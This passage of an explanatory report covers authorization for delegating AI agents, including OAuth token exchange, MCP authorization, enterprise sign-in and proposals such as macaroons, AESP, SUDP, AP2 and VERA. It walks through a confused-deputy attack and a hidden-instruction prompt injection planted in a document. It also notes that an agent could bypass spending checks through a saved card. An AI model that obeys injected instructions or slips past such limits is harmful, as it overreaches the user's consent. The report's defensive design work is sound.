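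Token exchange also leaves several protections to whoever runs the authorization server:

- **Narrower access.** The new token may have fewer scopes than the old one, as in the third hop, but the standard doesn't require this.
- **Withdrawal.** An exchange normally leaves the old token valid, and cancelling the old token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one. If the user withdraws consent after the third exchange, the booking tool may still be able to charge the card until its token expires. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts only a minute, which keeps this gap small.
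- **Separate rights for separate services.** An app can ask for one token that covers several services, but every scope then applies at every service.

The last point can cause unintended overreach, because the app is asking for every scope in the request at every service in the request. Suppose the host agent needs to read the user's calendar and write a booking. If it requests one token with `read` and `write` for both services, it asks for four rights when it needs only two. One of the extra rights would let it change the calendar, so it could move the work meeting that clashes with the flight.

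### How MCP uses OAuth

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision, avoids this by tying each token to one server. Suppose the booking tool is on a remote MCP server:

1. The app calls the server without a token. The server refuses, tells the app where to find its authorization server and should list the scopes it needs.
2. The app opens the authorization page in the user's browser. Its request has to identify the booking server as the place where it will use the token.
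3. The user logs in and agrees, and the app receives a token.
4. The app sends the token with each request. The server has to check that the token was meant for it and reject any other.

MCP makes authorization optional, and its OAuth procedure applies only to servers that communicate over the web. A server that runs on the user's computer and exchanges messages directly with the app should instead take its credentials from the computer's settings. If the user saved a key there months ago, no consent screen appears when an agent uses it.

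The booking server must not pass the app's token on to the payment service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token from the payment service's own authorization server. With separate tokens, a thief who steals a token from one company can't use it at the next, and each company can tell from its logs who really called. Forwarding the token could also let an app get around limits that the booking server should enforce, such as a maximum number of requests.

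The ban on forwarding also breaks the chain of consent into separate links. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that an MCP deployment may involve relationships across several systems and organizations. The core specification secures the link between app and server, but it doesn't require the token at the next link to record the user's original request or even the app that made it. The booking company might ask the user to log in at the payment service, or it might use credentials it already holds. In the second case, the payment service can verify the booking company's authority without learning what the user agreed to.

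### Asking for more access when needed

An app can request more access as it needs it. If its token lacks a scope required for a call, the server should refuse the call and list the missing scopes. The app can then ask the authorization server for a broader token, a process the specification calls step-up authorization. The Lisbon user could first let the host agent look at rooms and later let it book one.

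The server can choose the required scopes based on the details of a request. For example, a booking server could require an extra scope for any room over €1,000, so the €1,200 room would lead to a new authorization request. This would be a useful safeguard, but the server would set the threshold, and the user's own limit of €900 would still have no effect.

After a step-up, the app normally keeps its earlier access. It combines the scopes it requested before with the new ones:

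S_new = S_previous ∪ S_required.

This saves the user from approving the same access again, but the set of scopes grows with each step. The procedure doesn't remove a scope once the agent has finished with it. If the user approves the extra scope for one expensive room, the agent may not need new consent for the next one.

If a server doesn't specify which scopes it needs, the app requests every scope the server advertises. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this by saying that general-purpose apps usually don't know enough about a service to choose, so the authorization server and the user can decide at the consent screen. This relies heavily on a screen that many people may not read. The advertised list is supposed to be short, but the same guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. If a server makes this mistake and also doesn't specify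 which scopes it needs, apps will request every possible scope.

### The confused deputy

A user's consent to an intermediary can end up serving someone the user never approved. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, because a program with legitimate authority (the deputy) uses it for the wrong party.

In one version, a booking server gives many apps access to an airline's system. The airline knows the booking server by a single fixed identifier, whichever app is calling. An attack could go as follows:

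1. The user connects Travel Assistant through the booking server and approves the access on the airline's consent screen. The airline's authorization server stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember this.
2. An attacker registers a malicious app with the booking server and sends the user a link.
3. The user clicks the link. The airline recognizes the booking server's identifier, finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
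4. The booking server receives the airline's authorization and sends a code of its own to the address the attacker registered.
5. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and can now use the airline account through the booking server.

The airline had correctly recorded that the user approved the booking server, but it could not tell that a different app was now behind the request.

The booking server can solve this by asking for consent separately for each app before it sends the user to the airline. It has to keep a list of the apps each user has approved. Its consent page must name the app, list the access it wants at the airline and show the address that will receive the result. If the server uses a cookie to remember the answer, the cookie must apply only to that app.

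The app's name on the consent page isn't always reliable. A malicious program on the user's computer can present a well-known app's public identifier, so that the user sees the familiar name, and receive the result at a local address. The specification requires authorization servers to show the receiving address clearly and recommends an extra warning when all of an app's receiving addresses are local, but few people would know how to interpret this information.

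The user also approves each app as a whole rather than each agent that connects through it. The host agent and its subagents normally connect through the same app, so they share its identifier and its entry on the list. When the user approves Travel Assistant, the booking server can't determine whether the flight subagent or the one writing the packing list will use that approval.

### When the employer consents

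InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) reports that MCP now has a stable extension that lets employees sign in once instead of separately approving what may be dozens of services. An administrator decides in advance which MCP servers employees may use.

The extension relies on the company's identity provider, the system that already handles employees' logins. According to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the process works like this:

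1. The employee logs in to the app with a work account, and the app receives proof of the login.
2. The app sends this proof to the identity provider and asks for access to a particular MCP server.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy, such as which groups may use the server. If the policy allows access, it issues a signed grant.
4. The app exchanges the grant for an access token at the MCP server's authorization server, without sending the employee to a consent screen.

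Model Context Protocol's announcement describes the idea as "Authorize once, inherit everywhere". Okta was the first supported identity provider. Anthropic and VS Code had added support on the app side, and servers from Asana, Figma and others accepted the new grants. Atlassian described its support as a private beta.

There is a strong case for this when the data belongs to the employer. A worker connecting to the company's project tracker has no better claim than the administrator to decide who may use it. The scheme also makes it harder to connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake, and the company can withdraw access in one place. Withdrawal may not be immediate, though Model Context Protocol describes it that way. It stops the identity provider from issuing new grants, but a token that a server has already issued may keep working until it expires or the server cancels it, because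 token exchange doesn't guarantee that cancellations carry over.

However, the administrator's policy reflects the employee's role, not the task. A travel manager's role may permit bookings for the whole company, even when the manager has asked the agent to book only one trip to Lisbon. In Zhou and Zhang's terms, the policy helps define the user's authority, but the agent still needs a grant for the task. Without the consent screen, the app's own permission prompts may be the employee's only chance to refuse. If the app runs in a mode that skips those prompts, an agent may reach every approved server without the employee making any decision after logging in.

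### Drafts on agents acting for users

The signed grant in this scheme comes from work at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and each version is valid for at most six months. A draft has somewhat more standing once an IETF working group adopts it.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), which the OAuth working group has adopted, defines the grant. It was still a draft in May 2026, although the MCP extension that uses it is stable. Under the draft, the service's authorization server may refuse a grant or issue a token with less access. The grant must identify the user and the app, and the draft treats identifying other actors as an extension.

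Senarath and Dissanayaka proposed that the consent screen should show the agent along with the app and the scopes. The app's request identifies the agent in a field called `requested_actor`. Before issuing a token, the authorization server also checks a credential from the agent to confirm that it is the one the user approved. A different agent in the same app therefore couldn't use that approval to get a token.

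This would partly answer who may use an approval. But the consent screen would show only one agent, and a name like `actor-finance-v1`, the draft's example, would mean little to most people. The authorization server also has to recognize the agent beforehand. The draft's detailed rules make the consent screen optional, and the proposal doesn't explain how consent would extend to the agent's own subagents. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* expired on 26 February 2026 with no further version.

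Other drafts from 2026 take up different parts of the problem, and none of them is a finished standard:

- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to use the `act` field across several kinds of token. The version from April had an expiry date of 1 November.
- Kasselman (2026) and others describe how agents can use existing OAuth, with a separate procedure for cases where a user delegates access. Their June version had an expiry date of 3 December.
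- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combine several extensions to cover evidence of the user's consent and delegation over more than one hop. This draft dates from July and is valid until January 2027.
- Kumar (2026) combines human consent with delegation that narrows at each step, but leaves payments and records of spending to other specifications. The August version is valid until March 2027.

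The working group has struggled to keep up with new drafts. George Fletcher told a June meeting that 32 drafts on agents and delegation had appeared in six months, according to IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). Fletcher had counted them with Claude's help. Seven dealt with the mechanics of delegation. Fletcher argued that agents need something more capable than one field for the user and another for the current actor.

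Others at the meeting doubted that the group was ready to choose. Bjorn Hjelm saw many solutions but no agreement on the problem. Dick Hardt, who edited the original OAuth 2.0 standard and now backs a different protocol for agents, thought OAuth lacked the right foundation. Pieter Kasselman said small changes could help existing systems soon, while replacements might take nearly a decade.

In July, the IETF group's sessions included presentations on use cases for agent authorization and gaps in current standards (IETF, 2026). A proposed charter for the group lists "Complex Delegation" among its tasks, which includes agents that act across several organizations.

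### What a scope cannot express

A service can easily enforce a scope because the scope names an operation. If a token contains only `bookings:read`, the booking server can refuse every attempt to book, whatever the agent was told.

But scopes are usually broad. Zhou and Zhang describe the scopes in MCP and Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, as coarse-grained. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) give the example of an agent that should be able to edit proposals but not budgets. A scope such as `files:write` lets it edit both. Ibrahim and Li also note that MCP's newer version of OAuth improves security without changing what scopes and delegation mean.

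Services could define narrower scopes, but users would then face more requests. Model Context Protocol's guidance warns that people may reject a screen that lists too many scopes, but it also recommends asking for related scopes together to avoid repeated interruptions. A service that groups scopes this way may ask for permission to cancel bookings when the agent only needs to make one.

Narrower scopes would still leave out the user's purpose. Reading the calendar to find a free weekend and reading it to write a packing list need the same scope, `calendar:read`, so the calendar service can't determine which purpose the user intended. Under the Model Context Protocol, servers shouldn't treat a scope as sufficient by itself and should also apply their own rules, but they can apply the user's limits only if they have received them.

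Consent under OAuth also tends to outlast the task. MCP recommends short-lived access tokens, mainly to limit the damage if someone steals one. But the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which lets the app get new access tokens without asking the user again. The user's consent can then last for months even if each access token expires after an hour, so an app approved to book hotels for a trip to Lisbon can still book them in the spring, after the user has come home.

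If consent expires very quickly, a long task might stop halfway while the agent waits for the user to log in again. The harder problem is that circumstances can change while a token is valid. Ibrahim and Li point out that a token's contents stay fixed once the server has issued it. A cancelled conference may end a human agent's authority to book the trip, but the access token will still work.

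## What do newer proposals add to OAuth?

With OAuth, the payment service in the Lisbon example can learn that the booking tool is acting for the user. But the scopes can't express the €900 limit, and a token can remain valid after the user's consent has ended. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that when developers apply OAuth to agents without changing it, the agent either reuses the user's own token and looks like the user, or holds a permanent key with far more access than it needs.

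Newer proposals are meant to narrow a grant at each step, track limits that several agents share, tie an approval to one exact action, and withdraw authority from agents that are already running.

### Narrowing a grant at each step

The basic rule is attenuation: a grant can shrink when an agent passes it on, but it can't grow. If G is the set of things an agent may do, then for every subagent

G_subagent ⊆ G_parent.

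If every link in the chain follows this rule, no subagent can hold authority that the user didn't give the host agent. Token exchange allows this narrowing but doesn't require it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a widely used login standard built on OAuth, requires systems to narrow authority this way and to validate the whole delegation chain.

The rule still allows a subagent to get an exact copy of its parent's grant, so the subagent writing the packing list could keep access to the calendar and the credit card. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a design from Google DeepMind, sets a stricter rule that gives a subagent only the resources its subtask requires.

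They suggest enforcing it with tokens based on macaroons, a format from 2014 that lets anyone holding a token add limits to it. Macaroons rely on a function called HMAC, which turns a text and a secret key into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. For the Lisbon trip, it could work like this:

1. The booking service has a secret key K. It creates a token with an identifier n, computes the code s₀ = HMAC(K, n), and gives n and s₀ to the host agent.
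2. The host agent adds the limit c₁, "only in Lisbon". It computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁), using the old code as the key, and gives the hotel subagent n, c₁ and s₁. It keeps s₀ to itself.
3. The hotel subagent starts a helper to compare rooms. It adds c₂, "search only", computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂), and passes on n, both limits and s₂.
4. The helper sends all of this to the booking service with its request. The service starts from K, recomputes s₀, s₁ and s₂, and checks that the final code matches. It then checks the request against both limits.

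The helper can't remove "search only", because it would then have to present s₁, which it never received and can't compute from s₂. It could add another limit, such as "only in Porto", but that would make the token useless, because the service requires a request to meet every limit.

The host agent can narrow the token without contacting the booking service, which is convenient when it starts subagents in the middle of a task. With token exchange, an authorization server has to issue each new token. After narrowing a token, though, the host agent still holds the original, and the scheme doesn't prevent it from giving that one to a subagent by mistake.

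### Limits that several agents share

Attenuation doesn't protect a shared budget. Two subagents, each with a €900 limit, both satisfy the subset rule but can spend €1,800 between them. Macaroons don't help, because each subagent's copy of the token passes its own check and contains no record of the other subagent's spending.

The limits handed to subagents have to add up to no more than the parent's budget B:

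b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol that enforces this rule in software for agents that pay in cryptocurrency. When a subagent starts, the protocol deducts its limit from its parent's remaining budget. With €500 for the flight and €400 for the hotel, the Lisbon budget would change as follows.

| Event | Host agent can still assign | Flight subagent has | Hotel subagent has |
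|---|---|---|---|
| The user sets the budget | €900 | – | – |
| The flight subagent starts | €400 | €500 | – |
| The hotel subagent starts | €0 | €500 | €400 |
| The flight subagent buys a €480 ticket | €0 | €20 | €400 |
| The hotel subagent tries to book a €1,200 room | €0 | €20 | €400 |

The last payment exceeds the hotel subagent's limit, so AESP sends it to the user for review. The parent can't approve it.

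AESP checks the budget and reserves the money in a single step. If the hotel subagent sends two payments of €300 at once, only €100 is left when AESP checks the second. Once the program has signed a payment, it keeps the money reserved even if the payment seems to have failed, because the agent could still send the signed payment later.

A single €900 pool with the same check would be more flexible than a fixed split, but the first subagent to book could leave too little for the other.

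AESP's strictness also creates work for the user, who has to sign a certificate and a spending policy for every new subagent. Wang acknowledges that someone who gets 50 review requests in half an hour may stop inspecting them, and the protocol doesn't yet limit how many requests an agent can make.

The protocol has an open-source implementation with 208 software tests, but Wang has left the experimental results for a later report. Wang plans to test it on 1,500 invented payment requests and aims to block at least 90% of the unauthorized ones, interrupt at most 5% of the legitimate ones, and add less than 200 milliseconds to a typical payment.

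### Approving an exact action

A budget limits how much an agent can spend, but the user may also want to approve a particular purchase. An existing OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), lets an app describe the access it wants in more detail than a scope allows. For the hotel, the request could include:

```json
{
  "type": "hotel_booking",
  "actions": ["book"],
  "city": "Lisbon",
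  "max_total": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "400.00" }
}
```

The authorization server can show these details on the consent screen and attach them to the token. The request can now include the budget, but the booking company has to define what a `hotel_booking` request may contain and what each field means. If it applies `max_total` to each booking separately, the agent could still book two rooms for €400 each.

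The agent also receives the resulting token and can use it again until it expires. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, want to avoid giving the agent anything reusable. In their protocol, a separate program called a custodian keeps the user's passwords and keys, and the agent can only propose actions:

1. The hotel subagent proposes an operation o, such as paying €380 to a named hotel, once, within the next ten minutes.
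2. The custodian creates a random number r that works only once, and sends it with the proposal to the user's device.
3. The device displays the operation. If the user agrees, the device signs the code β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)), typically with a passkey. H is a hash function, which produces a different short code if anything in its input changes, and ‖ means that the parts are joined together.
4. The custodian recomputes β from the operation it received and checks the signature. If someone has changed €380 to €1,200, the codes don't match and the custodian refuses.
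5. If they match, the custodian makes the payment and gives the subagent only the result.

The user's approval also includes a key that unlocks the stored passwords, so a thief who copies the custodian's files can't read them.

This protects the user only if the description is complete. If the hotel's system accepts a non-refundable rate option that the description omits, the user signs without knowing about it. The protocol also doesn't determine how often to ask the user. A user can sign a list of operations together, or give unlimited approval for low-risk actions such as reading an inbox. Signing every action separately would bring back approval fatigue, and unlimited approvals again depend on well-chosen limits on what they cover.

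Yu and colleagues built a working version that took an average of 1.21 milliseconds per call, compared with 0.45 milliseconds for a direct call with an ordinary token. They tested it on one machine with simulated passkey hardware, and the figure excludes the time a person needs to read and approve the request. The test shows that the cryptography is fast, but it did not measure whether people would check what they sign.

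Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed documents called mandates for purchases. A checkout mandate covers the purchase, and a payment mandate covers the charge to a particular card or account. Each can be open, which sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to choose, or closed, which contains the final details. What the user approves depends on whether they are present when the agent buys.

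| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves | The finished checkout and its payment | Limits, such as a budget and which cards the agent may use |
| Who approves the final purchase | The user | The agent, within those limits |
| What the companies checking it receive | Closed mandates | Closed mandates |

In the Lisbon example, a user who is present would see the hotel, dates and price before agreeing. A user who is asleep would have approved something like "at most €400, with this card" the evening before. The agent would then sign the closed mandates with its own key, as AP2 describes for purchases made without the user. A code computed from the checkout links the two mandates, so nobody can attach the payment approval to a different purchase.

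An open mandate could also lead to duplicate purchases. AP2 forbids an agent from creating overlapping mandates until it receives a receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed. The agent itself has to follow this rule, so two subagents working from the same open mandate would need a shared record to comply.

The first version of AP2 covered only purchases made with the user present. The current specification also describes purchases made while the user is absent. In those cases, the protocol can show that the user set the limits and the agent chose the hotel.

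### Withdrawing consent from running subagents

A user who cancels the trip halfway through wants every subagent to stop. Even with short-lived tokens, an agent can keep working for a while. If it performs v actions a minute, its token lasts TTL minutes, and news of the withdrawal takes δ minutes to arrive, it may perform up to about

v × (TTL + δ)

further actions. With two actions a minute, a five-minute token and a one-minute delay, that is 12 actions, more than enough to book a hotel.

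In Ibrahim and Li's authorization framework, a central program stores who has delegated what to whom and checks the current record before each action. When the user removes a delegation, the next check fails for every agent that depended on it, so the user doesn't have to wait for a token to expire.

Ibrahim and Li tested a prototype on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 recorded relations. The typical check took less than 7 milliseconds even in the largest test. Adding the agent rules made the average check take up to 2.2 times as long, because a few checks were much slower. This approach works well inside one company, but every agent and service has to consult the same trusted system.

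Withdrawing permission is more complicated when an agent has authority from several sources. Suppose the flight and hotel subagents use the same payment helper, and the user cancels only the hotel subagent's permission to use it. If the software shuts down the helper and everything below it, the flight subagent can no longer buy a ticket.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose their authority. They draw the delegations as a graph G, with an arrow from each agent to those it has authorized. If the user withdraws the delegation e, the agents that should stop are

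T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e).

Here reach(G) is the set of agents connected by an unbroken chain of delegations to a trusted starting point, such as the user. An agent therefore loses its authority only if every chain leading to it included the withdrawn delegation. The payment helper can continue because the flight subagent still authorizes it.

A company can also cancel too few delegations when a chain crosses company boundaries. If the booking company cancels only the delegations in its own records, it may miss an agent at another company that got all its authority through one of those delegations. VERA's rule requires that agent to stop too.

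A program has to evaluate simultaneous withdrawals of permission together. If the user withdraws both subagents' permission to use the payment helper, a program that checks each withdrawal separately will find a valid chain through the other subagent each time and let the helper continue. In tests on random graphs, checking withdrawals separately missed at least one agent that should have lost permission in about 21% of nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals.

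Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflows and inputs in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, repeating each 20 times. They selected 320 cases in which a delegation was withdrawn but a shared helper agent still had another valid source of authority. Their rule kept the helper running in all 320 cases, while shutting down everything below the withdrawn delegation stopped it every time. This confirms that the software follows the rule, but it doesn't show how often real agents share helpers, because the researchers designed the workflows.

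With VERA, a company that receives proof of a withdrawal can verify it without contacting a central server. This took about 46 milliseconds for a graph of 200 agents and 464 milliseconds for 2,000. But VERA doesn't deliver the proof to the companies and agents that need it, so a subagent may keep working until the proof arrives.

The rule itself also has a gap. After the user cancels the hotel subagent's access, the payment helper keeps its general permission to make payments, so it might still pay for the hotel if it already has instructions for the booking. Liu and colleagues note that authority tied to a particular path through the graph would need a different rule.

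None of these methods can undo an action. For example, AESP lets the user freeze an agent, which cancels its pending review requests and blocks new payments. But a payment that has already left the program can still go through.

### Three broader frameworks

The proposals above each deal with a specific problem, but three others describe delegation as a whole. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) extends OAuth and OpenID Connect so that a credential can link an agent to the person it acts for. Tomašev and colleagues imagine large markets in which agents hire one another. Ibrahim and Li add agents to the permission systems that organizations already have.

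| | *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* | Tomašev and colleagues | Ibrahim and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a delegation is recorded | In a token that links the agent to a user | In tokens and contracts between agents | In a central record that changes as agents work |
| What limits an agent | The permissions in its token | The needs of its subtask, and its reputation | The user's own access, the agent's current work area and any added conditions |
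| How changes reach agents | The user could set a policy in one place that then applies to all their agents | Suspicious behaviour cancels tokens along the whole chain | Removing a delegation takes effect at the next check |
| Evidence | A technical design | A conceptual design | Mathematical proofs and a tested prototype |

South and colleagues' approach would probably be the easiest to introduce, because companies could keep their existing login systems. Ibrahim and Li object that recursive delegation would require many nested tokens, each with fixed contents. Their framework uses live checks instead, but it depends on a central system.

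In their framework, an agent may open a document only if there is a chain of valid delegations from a user who may open it and the agent has an active session in the right part of the organization. They prove that their rules always enforce both conditions. But they don't provide a general way to determine whether one grant is narrower than another, because that depends on what is being granted. Software can check that €400 is less than €900, but someone has to define whether "may change a booking" is narrower than "may cancel a booking".

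Tomašev and colleagues pay more attention to responsibility. They propose checkpoints in long chains, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything done further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. An AI agent can't be liable itself, so unless a company accepts liability for the agent's actions, the checkpoint would only produce another prompt.

The measurements of SUDP, VERA, and Ibrahim and Li's framework all come from prototypes in controlled tests. Companies already use MCP's sign-in extension for employers, but it does much less to limit individual tasks.

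Common standards are still developing. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published the white paper *Identity management for agentic AI* in 2025. According to Ibrahim and Li, the OpenID community has examined where OAuth can be extended for agents and where it reaches its limits. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an August 2026 report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, still listed agent identity standards among the gaps that make agents harder to control.

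### Who chooses the limits?

All these systems can correctly enforce a badly chosen limit. If the user wants to book in Lisbon but the host agent's first token allows bookings anywhere in Europe, attenuation will keep its subagents within Europe but not within Lisbon. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that choose permissions by comparing a task's meaning with the available scopes. This choice may depend on a model, so a misinterpretation of what the user wants can produce a cryptographically secure token with the wrong permissions.

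The reply is that the mistake can't grow further down the chain, because a subagent misled by a web page can misuse the permissions it has but can't give itself or its helpers new ones. Software can also ask people for limits that most of them understand, such as a budget or travel dates, instead of OAuth scopes, which few could choose between. For work tasks, Ibrahim and Li's framework reuses an organization's existing access rules, so nobody has to write a separate set for each agent.

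Existing rules can allow more than a particular task needs, though. In AESP, a payment can go ahead if any one of the agent's active policies allows it. If the user's earlier policy with a €5,000 limit for business travel still covers the agent, a new policy with a €900 limit won't prevent a €1,200 booking. The user also has to remove or narrow the old policy.

### Who enforces them?

A limit in a token has no effect if the service ignores it. The booking company has to understand "only in Lisbon", check each hotel's city, and refuse requests that don't match. Many services might not bother to support detailed limits for agents, especially if doing so could reduce their sales.

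An intermediary can enforce some limits without the service's help. SUDP's custodian uses the same passwords and keys that services accept today, so the hotel doesn't have to change its website. AESP likewise checks each payment before signing it. But the user has to trust the intermediary. Software that takes over SUDP's custodian during an operation could steal the credentials in use.

The intermediary also has to be the agent's only way to act. A card saved on the hotel's website could let the agent bypass both AESP's budget and SUDP's signature. Wang states that the guarantee fails if an agent can reach the signing functions directly. Ibrahim and Li's protection against misuse likewise depends on every attempted access passing through a checkpoint.

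Enforcement is therefore most realistic where agents can reach an important resource in only a few ways. A bank could require a valid mandate for every payment an agent makes. It would be much harder to make every website, app and file on a user's computer enforce the same grant.

### The right permission for the wrong purpose

An agent can stay within a narrow grant and still do something the user doesn't want. An agent permitted to book one hotel in Lisbon for at most €400 could choose the wrong week or a room above a nightclub. An approval tied to an exact command has the same weakness as Wang's credential for Claude Code, because the command can match the approval and still have side effects the user didn't want.

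Narrow permissions at least limit the damage. In an example from Ibrahim and Li, a developer lets a planning agent delegate work to a reading agent, which reads documents, and a coding agent, which can change code. A document contains a hidden instruction to publish the project's code. The reading agent may be fooled, but it can't publish the code because it has no access to it. It could still write a misleading summary that persuades the planning agent to ask the coding agent for a harmful change.

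Designers can also turn parts of the purpose into limits that software can check. Dates and a maximum distance from the conference venue would rule out many bad hotels. With an exact approval, the user may also notice the wrong week before signing. But neither method helps much with a requirement like "a quiet hotel", or with an agent that reads the calendar for the wrong reason.

For such cases, Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question unclear instructions instead of passing them on. They warn that small misunderstandings can spread through a long chain if each agent simply complies. This could prevent mistakes that tokens can't, but it relies on the agent's judgment. Yu and colleagues leave it to other safeguards, such as monitoring and sandboxes, to govern what an agent chooses to propose. A token can keep a hotel booking below €400, but someone still has to judge whether it is the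 kind of hotel the user wanted.
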